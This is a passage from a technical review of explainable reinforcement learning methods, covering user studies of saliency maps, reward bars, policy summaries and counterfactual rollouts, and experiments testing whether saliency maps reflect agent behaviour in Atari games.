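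The researchers computed the saliency maps from perturbations instead of gradients. They changed one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measured how much each component changed. They then scaled the maps by the largest values found in 16,855 episodes. This avoids the normalisation problem of the air traffic agent's bars, but the maps still track changes in value rather than changes in the agent's choice.

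The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, and 78% had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. Each saw one of four displays: the game alone (the control), with saliency maps, with reward bars, or with both. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target before they saw its action and any explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions as a measure of each person's mental model. They gave 25% for each of four basic concepts, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. They also gave small bonuses for extra insights and made small deductions for errors.

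| Comparison of mental model scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against the control | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and the researchers count results below 0.05 as significant. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. Half of the people with reward bars in the second row also had saliency maps, so that row doesn't show that bars work alone. The experiment also doesn't show that the two tools strengthen each other. If each produced a modest gain and the gains added up, the same pattern could easily appear in groups of about 30 people.

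### What participants noticed and what they missed

Reward bars helped people understand the agent's objective. Of the 46 participants who wrote that it maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. The bar for damage to friendly units was often strongly negative even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, although the finished agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to Sarsa. During training the agent sometimes attacked allies at random, and the learned values still included the penalty for those attacks after exploration had stopped.

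The bars were faithful because the agent did choose by adding up these values, but they were wrong as forecasts of what the finished agent would do. An auditor can look for such errors directly by recording the discounted rewards of each type after a given decision, averaging them over many runs and comparing the averages with the components. Juozapaitis and colleagues found another error just by checking signs, because one of their agents had large positive values for components that could only bring penalties.

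Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, sometimes going on what amounted to suicide missions. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps. But about half of all participants had seen them, so chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the maps about 15% of the time.

The prediction results were much less encouraging, as accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve during the session. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing. In one such case, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. Some people with both explanations predicted correctly because the saliency maps showed them that the agent's own health mattered.

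Showing people both explanations could also hurt their performance. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

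The researchers acknowledge that their game was deliberately simple, and that the time limits and small number of decisions may have affected what people learned. The score is also of limited use for an audit because it measures how well a person describes how the agent decides. Someone can score well without being able to say how often the agent fails or breaks a rule.

### After-action review

The same research group later concluded that its participants had faced two tasks at once. As Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe it, people had to understand the agent and also invent a procedure for doing so. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, supply such a procedure, adapted from a debriefing method that the US Army developed in the 1970s:

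1. A facilitator explains the rules of the evaluation and the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor writes down what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches and describes what happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, and then studies the agent's own explanation.
6. The assessor says what the agent should change, and may also say whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
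7. After the last decision, the assessor reviews the whole session.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the session. Their order matters because a person who has committed to a prediction can't easily decide afterwards that the agent's action was obvious.

The agent's explanation should also include claims that later events can prove wrong. Dodge and colleagues used an agent that plays a custom StarCraft II game by predicting the next two rounds and searching through the possible moves. In a study with 22 people, half saw the tree of predicted moves and states, and half saw only the value of each possible action. The people with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. In their four bug reports, the people without the tree questioned only the agent's strategy, for instance why it had left money unspent. People with the tree could also point to failed predictions,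 such as an expected attack on the bottom lane when the enemy attacked at the top. The study was too small for a statistical comparison, and it measured how people reasoned, not whether they were right. The tree could also mislead people. In an earlier study with 11 people, several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the review procedure itself in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). All 65 participants saw the same explanations, which contained ten known faults in the agent's predictions, but only 33 used the review procedure. In one fault, the agent predicted two new units from a building that could produce only one per round.

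| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Reporting more problems would tend to uncover more faults, but would not explain why a larger share of the reports was correct. The paper's statement that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find a given fault is based on an odds ratio. By the averages in the table, they found about three times as many faults. Reviewers also spent more time on the task, answered extra questions and could label the problems they found, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped.

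The faults arose naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them. They also hid large parts of the search tree and told participants in advance that the agent would lose and that their job was to find its problems. Even with this help, people who followed the review missed about three quarters of the faults in a two-hour session.

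## Pac-Man and driving agents shown through clips, reward parts and alternative actions

In the strategy game study, people judged the agent from 14 decisions that the researchers had chosen. A working agent makes far more decisions than anyone can watch, so an auditor explaining single decisions needs a rule for choosing which ones to explain. Most tests of such rules use agents that play Ms. Pac-Man or drive on a simulated highway. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pills in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The maze also has a few power pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and let the player eat them for extra points.

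### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The best-known rule comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who select the states where the choice of action makes the most difference to the agent's expected return. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values, a measure that Saulières traces back to work by Clouse in 1996:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

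With the settings from their experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 games in the simulator, and the algorithm computes the importance of each state along the way.
2. While the summary has fewer than five clips, the algorithm adds a clip for the current state. After that, it adds one only if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, whose clip it then removes.
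3. Each clip has 40 consecutive states and ends 10 states after the important one, so that a viewer can see what led up to it and what followed.
4. After choosing a state, the algorithm ignores the next 50 states to keep clips from overlapping.

For the hospital robot with the 200-point penalty, the best action at the fork is worth 88 and the worst 80, so the importance is 8. When the robot is beside the yellow strip, past the slippery floor and five steps from the ward, going on is worth 100 − 5 = 95. Stepping onto the strip would lose 200 points and add two steps, so that action is worth −107. The importance is 202, so the algorithm would give this state much higher priority than the fork. The clip would show the robot walking past the strip, as it should.

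All five clips could easily show the robot passing the same strip. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A clip of the fork can then stay in the summary, because the algorithm doesn't compare it with states beside the strip.

Amir and Amir tested both versions by asking people to pick the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If half the people choose correctly with random clips, about 70% would with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, which were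 misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the hardest comparison was between the two weaker agents, and the odds of a correct choice there were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Many people explained their choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

### What the value gap leaves out

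A state's importance depends on the agent's own Q-values, so errors in those values also affect which clips a viewer sees. Suppose the robot never stepped onto the strip deliberately during training, and its network assigns that action a Q-value of 93, as if stepping there would only waste two steps. The state's computed importance then falls from 202 to 2, which is lower than the fork's. The summary omits the state where a wrong step would do the most harm because the robot hasn't learned that the step is harmful.

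Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the importance values of several agents. This would help only if some of the other agents had learned about the danger. When the constraint is known, an auditor can avoid the problem by choosing clips based on measured events, such as the robot's closest approach to the strip in each run.

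A summary can miss danger even when the Q-values are accurate. If the robot is as likely to slide when it walks on as when it waits, the risk lowers both values equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Once a fall is unavoidable, every action is equally bad, so the gap doesn't reveal the danger either. A clip of an earlier state might include the fall, but the algorithm doesn't search for falls. And a rare slide may not occur in any of the 50 runs. Summaries also don't show how often events happen, so a viewer who sees one collision in five clips can't tell whether the agent crashes every day or once a year.

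Summaries can also make different agents look the same. Amitai and Amir (2021) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two agents may consider the same states important and act identically in them, but differ widely everywhere else. Some methods therefore use other criteria. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, selects clips by more than the value gap. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) replace the clips with text. They convert 50 runs into written descriptions of what the agent observed and did, and have a language model summarise the agent's habits. According to one summary, an agent avoided obstacles well but sometimes made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. Participants preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well from the texts. A language model can invent a pattern,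 but an auditor can check a written claim by counting how often the behaviour occurs in the 50 runs.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether people understand an agent better when clips of its play also show which parts of the screen affect its output. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game score, one earned points only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught. The 133 participants, in four groups of about 33, saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random clips, with or without a green saliency map overlaid.

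The researchers had to change the importance formula from the gap between the best and worst actions to the gap between the best and second-best. The agents could choose among nine joystick positions, and some agents almost never chose certain ones. The Q-values for those positions were based on very little experience and could be arbitrarily low, which made the gap to the worst action meaningless. The new formula can still miss important states, because a state with two good actions and seven disastrous ones has a gap of almost zero.

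Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy in writing, and chose the better agent in each of three pairs. The effect size in the table is the rank-biserial correlation. It compares every person in one group with every person in the other, and equals the share of these comparisons in which the first group's member scored higher minus the share in which the second group's member did. A value of 0.34 means that the first group's member scored higher in about 67% of comparisons, with ties counted as half.

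| Comparison | Task | Average results | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected against random clips, no maps | Naming objects | 2.50 and 1.50 points | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Selected against random clips, both with maps | Naming objects | 2.55 and 0.73 points | 0.58 | 0.00003 |
| Selected against random clips, no maps | Choosing the better agent | 70% and 54% correct | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Maps against no maps, random clips | Choosing the better agent | 65% and 54% correct | 0.21 | 0.062 |
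| Maps against no maps, selected clips | Describing the strategy | 2.13 and 1.50 points | 0.20 | 0.088 |

The choice of clips clearly mattered. The maps had two small benefits, neither statistically significant, and may also have made people worse at naming objects. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps scored 0.73 for naming objects, compared with 1.50 for those without. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. They hadn't planned to test for harm, and one such result among many comparisons could be due to chance.

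Written descriptions scored higher mainly because people noticed that the agents responded to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had decided beforehand that this was a correct answer for all three agents. People would have difficulty knowing this without a saliency map, so part of the score may only measure whether they repeated what the maps showed. The maps were also largely the same whichever action they were supposed to explain.

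Most participants hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the naming task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did when they compared agents. Some people in pilot tests thought an agent was good because its highlighting was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. The moving picture also made the maps harder to follow.

### Replacing the maps with reward bars

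Some of the same researchers then tried reward decomposition in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). After excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed, the study had 127 participants for a driving simulator and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The driving agents earned different amounts for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. An agent called Fast and Furious, for example, had weights of 5, 8 and 1. Participants again saw selected or random states, with or without reward bars, and had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

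Reward bars improved accuracy in both environments, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS without bars beat random clips in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in driving. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant overall gain in either. The paper reports test statistics instead of effect sizes, but its results for two difficult questions give some idea of the scale:

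| What people saw | Fast and Furious prefers speed to lane changes | A Ms. Pac-Man agent prefers blue ghosts to normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The group that saw the combined explanations did best on both questions. However, guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, and no group did better than that on the question about the blue ghosts.

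The design also favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Participants had to say which reward an agent prefers, and the bars come close to showing the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct answers by watching each agent's Q-values and actions, so the answer key came partly from the same numbers as the bars. The groups with bars also saw still images while the others watched videos, so the groups differed in two ways.

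An auditor would also object that the driving display had a bar for each of the three positive rewards but none for crashes, so it could not show how much weight an agent gave to avoiding them. The researchers also updated each component separately, apparently by the older method, in which each component's update uses the next action that is best for that component alone. Bars learned this way can be badly wrong about what will happen next.

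### Showing the action not taken

A counterfactual rollout can check such forecasts. The auditor returns the simulator to an earlier state, forces a different action, lets the agent continue under its own policy and compares the new trajectory with the original. Amitai and Amir had used a similar procedure to compare two agents. One agent drives while the procedure tracks which action the other would choose. Whenever their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps before the simulator returns to that point. An auditor could use this procedure to compare a new agent with an older version or a trusted controller.

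Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, adapted the procedure to a single agent. At every state in 200 runs, their method, COViz, forces the agent's second-best action and then follows the policy for several more steps. The viewer sees both futures in one video, with a red rectangle for the car that took the other action. To choose which states to show, the method compares the values of the last states reached:

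$$I(s_i) = \big|\,V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\,\big|$$

$V$ is the agent's estimate of a state's value, $p$ marks the future after the chosen action, $q$ the future after the alternative, and $k$ is the number of steps, which was 7 in the study. The researchers had tried the ordinary value gap, but it selected states where the car had a strong incentive to return to its original path. The car did so immediately, so the two futures looked almost identical.

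In their main study, 115 people each saw three driving agents with one type of explanation and judged which rewards the agents preferred:

| Explanation | People | Correct answers | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 27 | 31% | 5.40 |
| Alternative futures | 30 | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 5.06 |
| Alternative futures and reward bars | 27 | 64% | 5.29 |

The group sizes and test statistics imply rank-biserial correlations of about 0.51 for the combination against bars alone and 0.62 against alternative futures alone, which are large compared with most effects in the saliency study. In a second study, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation. The combination again did best, with 63% correct against 48% for bars and 40% for alternative futures. It was always shown last, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the first study's result.

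The combination probably worked because the bars show what the agent expects from each action, while the rollouts show what follows in the simulator. Comparing the two also tests the agent's forecasts, which neither tool can do alone. If the agent expects a turn to earn more right-lane reward soon, but the car ends up in the same lane either way, that part of the forecast is wrong.

The method needs two changes to audit constraints. It still ranks states by the agent's own values, so a near-collision gets a low rank if the agent doesn't associate it with lost reward. An auditor can instead rank the pairs by measured violations, such as collisions or steps on the yellow strip. When outcomes depend on chance, one rollout per action is far too few, so the auditor has to repeat both futures many times and compare their violation rates.

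Changing only one action limits what the auditor can learn. If the hospital robot has to step sideways once, it steps back and arrives two steps late, so the auditor learns very little about the rest of the building. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions.

### Unfamiliar states and whole runs

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) had already forced longer detours, but to show how an agent behaves in places it rarely visits in training. The procedure pauses the agent at a random moment, uses a separate exploration policy to steer it somewhere unfamiliar, and then returns control to the agent. Because the agent gets there by legal moves, viewers never see an impossible state.

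The test environment had four connected rooms. The agent had trained starting in one room and usually failed when it started in another. After watching ten clips, people had to choose the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos. Those who had seen the detours were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those who saw "critical" states, where the agent strongly preferred one action, and 4% for those who saw random clips. Each group had only ten people, but the differences were significant.

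Guessing would give 33%, so the detours barely helped and the ordinary clips misled people. The clips had shown only successes in the familiar room, so people presumably expected the agent to keep succeeding, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always did. In a second task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given state. The detour group got 69% right and the other groups got 63% and 64%, with no significant difference. The researchers had programmed the exploration policy by hand to cover the whole small map evenly, which would be hard to do for a car or an aircraft.

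Another approach ranks complete runs instead of single states. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the value gap in each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average over the run:

$$I_{\tau} = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \Delta Q(s) \times \left| \frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})} \right|$$

Here τ is the run, |τ| its length and ΔQ the gap between the best and worst Q-values. In a spacecraft-landing game, the five top-ranked runs earned 207 points on average and took 319 steps. Ranking by the value gap alone selected runs that earned 117 points and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. The researchers then forced a different action at each state of the best run. All the resulting runs earned less than the original, whereas some alternatives to the run chosen by the value gap alone earned more than that run.

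This is a good way to find and explain an agent's best behaviour, but an auditor usually needs to find its worst behaviour. The procedure picks the run with the best outcome from the top of the ranking, so the alternatives' lower scores are not very surprising. Averaging also hides brief dangers. In a run of 300 steps, a single state with a value gap of 202 adds at most about 0.7 to the average if the goal factor doesn't exceed 1. The researchers note that the ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all alike, and they didn't test it on people.

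### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

In most of these studies, participants were asked which of two agents was better or which of two rewards an agent preferred. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked the more basic question of what an agent was trying to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. For each question, they saw a game situation and an explanation, and chose among the four goals. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

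| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 57% of 271 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 37% of 180 | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 28% of 220 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% of 188 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25%. The saliency maps came from the method in *Explain Your Move*, which makes them better founded than the air traffic agent's bars, but they did not help with this question. Even a faithful map for one action may contain very little information about a long-term goal.

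With the forecast of expected rewards, people did better than guessing mainly because one goal was easier to recognise than the others. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs, and they identified it correctly in 50.5% of cases. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%. Even with the videos, many people misidentified the goal of the agent that was meant to lose a life. Of 100 answers about it, 45 were correct, 28 gave pursuing power pills and ghosts as the goal, and 21 gave survival.

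Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were correct, compared with 29% of unconfident answers. Most of that difference came from the videos, which produced more confidence and more correct answers. For the description of the next action, confident answers were slightly less accurate than unconfident ones. Participants said they understood this description almost as well as the videos, but they were only about half as accurate with it.

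The earlier studies found similar mismatches between people's accuracy and their ratings. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In Septon and colleagues' experiments, reward bars improved accuracy without a matching rise in confidence or satisfaction. In the study of alternative futures, people who saw only clips were the least accurate but had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study of alternative futures, 53% ranked the most accurate explanation last, often because it gave them too much to take in. Outside reinforcement learning, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations of an AI system's answers raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but not the accuracy of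 their decisions. Researchers still use such ratings as evidence. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, assesses its explanations by how far participants agree that they understand the agents and can anticipate their next moves.

Auditors therefore can't treat their feeling that they understand an agent as evidence about the agent, but they can turn it into a prediction and test it. If five clips suggest that the robot always keeps one step away from the yellow strip, the auditor can count how often it comes closer in 10,000 recorded deliveries. Auditors can also measure how reliable their confidence is by writing it down beside each prediction and comparing it with the results.

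The participants in these studies were members of the public recruited through crowdsourcing sites, not professional auditors. Those in Towers and colleagues' study finished the survey in a median of 14 minutes. They could not run the agent themselves, and several said the explanations or the task were confusing. A specialist with a simulator and several weeks could be much more accurate.

The limited evidence on expertise is mixed. In Huber and colleagues' study, 19 participants had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among those shown selected clips, participants who also had saliency maps correctly chose the better agent 2.5 out of 3 times on average, compared with 1.6 for those without the maps, but each group had only four or five members. Towers and colleagues found that prior knowledge of AI did not predict accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people felt sure of their judgements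 because they didn't know what the summaries had left out, and an expert who watches the same five clips is missing the same information.

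## Pong and simulated-body agents whose saliency maps were checked against behaviour

Saliency maps did little to help people recognise what a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trying to do. They could still help an auditor if they showed which changes to the environment would make an agent fail. Testing this requires making those changes and measuring the agent's behaviour, which researchers rarely did before 2019.

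### Three ways to score an input

The air traffic agent's gradients measured the effect of very slight changes to an input. Perturbation methods make a larger change and compare the network's outputs before and after it. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small area of a game screen, which in Pong can smear out the ball and make its position uncertain. The saliency of the pixel (*i*, *j*) at the centre of the blur is

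$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the original screen, $I'_{ij}$ is the blurred one, and $u$ is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. The researchers argue that a blur has a visual meaning, whereas following the gradient tends to produce unrealistic images. But their measure can raise the same false alarm as the air traffic agent's gradients, because it also counts a blur that raises every action's score equally and so leaves the choice unchanged.

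Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the input alone. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. It starts with the value of the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

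Here $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer. The relevances of all the inputs add up to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) write in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that LRP explains the output itself, not its local variation.

These methods can rank the same inputs differently without any of them being wrong. Suppose an output equals 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is 2 but usually 1, and *b* is 10 but usually 9.

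| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| LRP | 6 | 10 |
| Perturbation that sets the input to 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Perturbation that restores the usual value | 3 | 1 |

Explanation methods often disagree in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

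In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five perturbation methods on game agents. They hid the whole screen, uncovered pixels in the order the map ranked them, and recorded how quickly the agent's output rose. In Pac-Man, maps from a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the hidden screen was black, compared with 0.53 for a random ranking. When the hidden screen was random noise, the same method scored 0.54 and the random ranking 0.85. No method did well on every measure. The methods also disagreed about the displayed game score. Four regularly highlighted it, but the method from *Explain Your Move* never did in the maps the researchers examined, probably because the score helps to predict the value of a state but not to choose an action.

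LRP has a different weakness when it uses a common rule that passes back only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that the resulting maps hardly depend on a network's later layers. Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and the rule always passes 60% of a neuron's relevance straight back and 40% to the other neuron in the layer before. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 60–40 after one layer, 52–48 after two and 50.4–49.6 after three. Relevance that starts entirely on the right ends up split 49.6–50.4, so the two maps are almost identical even though they explain different outputs. Sixt and colleagues found this effect even in a six-layer network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which input information a network uses,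 not a score for each input. If so, a highlighted area could be informative even if its exact percentage is not.

### Stories about games that nobody had tested

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. Before the shot, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this one predictable opponent. But the agent could also have followed the ball from memory, because it had a memory of earlier screens and the blur used to make the maps affected only the current one. Deflecting the ball unexpectedly would help decide between the two explanations, because an agent that replays a fixed series of actions would miss it.

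This claim is one of 46 that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of these came with an experiment, and all three held up. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside it, and the agent didn't eat the pellet. An untested claim may therefore be true, but some couldn't be tested at all. For example, it is hard to imagine an experiment that would refute the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

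Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a form that an experiment can contradict: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. The researcher then changes the state of the game, not just the pixels, because altered pixels may show a situation that the game could never produce. The team tested three claims of their own in Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

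In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and strong agents are known to dig a tunnel through the wall. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so the highlighting depended on location.

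The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or freezing it. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

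The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. In blur-based maps of ordinary play, saliency weakly increased as distance fell, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers instead moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. Their results justify this, but they don't show that the maps were useless. The score did affect the Amidar agent, as its maps suggested, although the maps didn't show how much each change to the score would harm the agent's performance. In the Breakout and enemy experiments, the researchers measured how saliency changed, not where the ball went or whether the agent escaped, so the agents might still aim at some tunnels and avoid nearby enemies.

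### One number per object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept this criticism and try to meet it with a method in five parts:

1. Quantification: replace the heat map with one number for each object.
2. Controlled comparison: compare agents that differ in one respect, such as the reward, on the same inputs.
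3. Behavioural tests: change the object or offer the agent a choice, and measure what it does.
4. Tracking over training: repeat the measurement on fixed inputs, so that any change must come from the network's weights.
5. Replication: repeat the main analyses with a plain gradient, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), and the blur method.

The number for each object is its average relevance, which the researchers call attention. It comes from two rounds of LRP. The first finds how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to the output, and the second finds how much each pixel contributes to each of those neurons. For an object $o$,

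$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k^{\text{out}}(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

$X$ is a set of 50 inputs and $S$ is the smallest set of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance of neuron *k* to the output, $P_o$ is the set of the object's pixels, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel *p* to neuron *k*. If two neurons carry 60% and 40% of the relevance, and the ball supplies 50% of the first neuron's relevance and 10% of the second's, the ball's share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

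Controlled comparison is necessary because an object can score highly for reasons unrelated to learning. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of the saliency was already larger before training began. Similarly, outside reinforcement learning, *Feature salience* (2026) reports that whether a watermark was a clue to the right answer explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance score. A higher score for the bricks than for the ball in one agent's map therefore means little, but a difference between two agents on the same screens is more informative.

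The profile requires every input to show all the objects without overlap, which for the hospital robot would exclude every moment when it is standing on the forbidden strip. The method also uses the positive-only LRP rule for the games, so Sixt and colleagues' objection applies. The replications with gradient and blur methods avoid this fault, but they measure effects on the last hidden layer, not on the choice of action. Only the behavioural tests can show whether the agent's actions depend on an object.

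### Breakout agents and the colour of the bricks

The first case study compares four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and QR-DQN learn the values of actions (QR-DQN learns the whole distribution of possible returns), while A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. In Breakout, about 60% of the attention ended up on the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

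The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward over 10 episodes, where −1 means the agent lost all its reward. The change came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training, but was about 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any algorithm. Scores in the normal game would not have revealed the sensitivity to brick colour on their own, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400.

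Another experiment varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Increasing it from 100 steps to a million raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers had similar scores but withstood the colour change better. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of algorithms because only one setting of the same algorithm changed, although there were only three agents per setting. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so attention to the bricks does not fully explain its failures.

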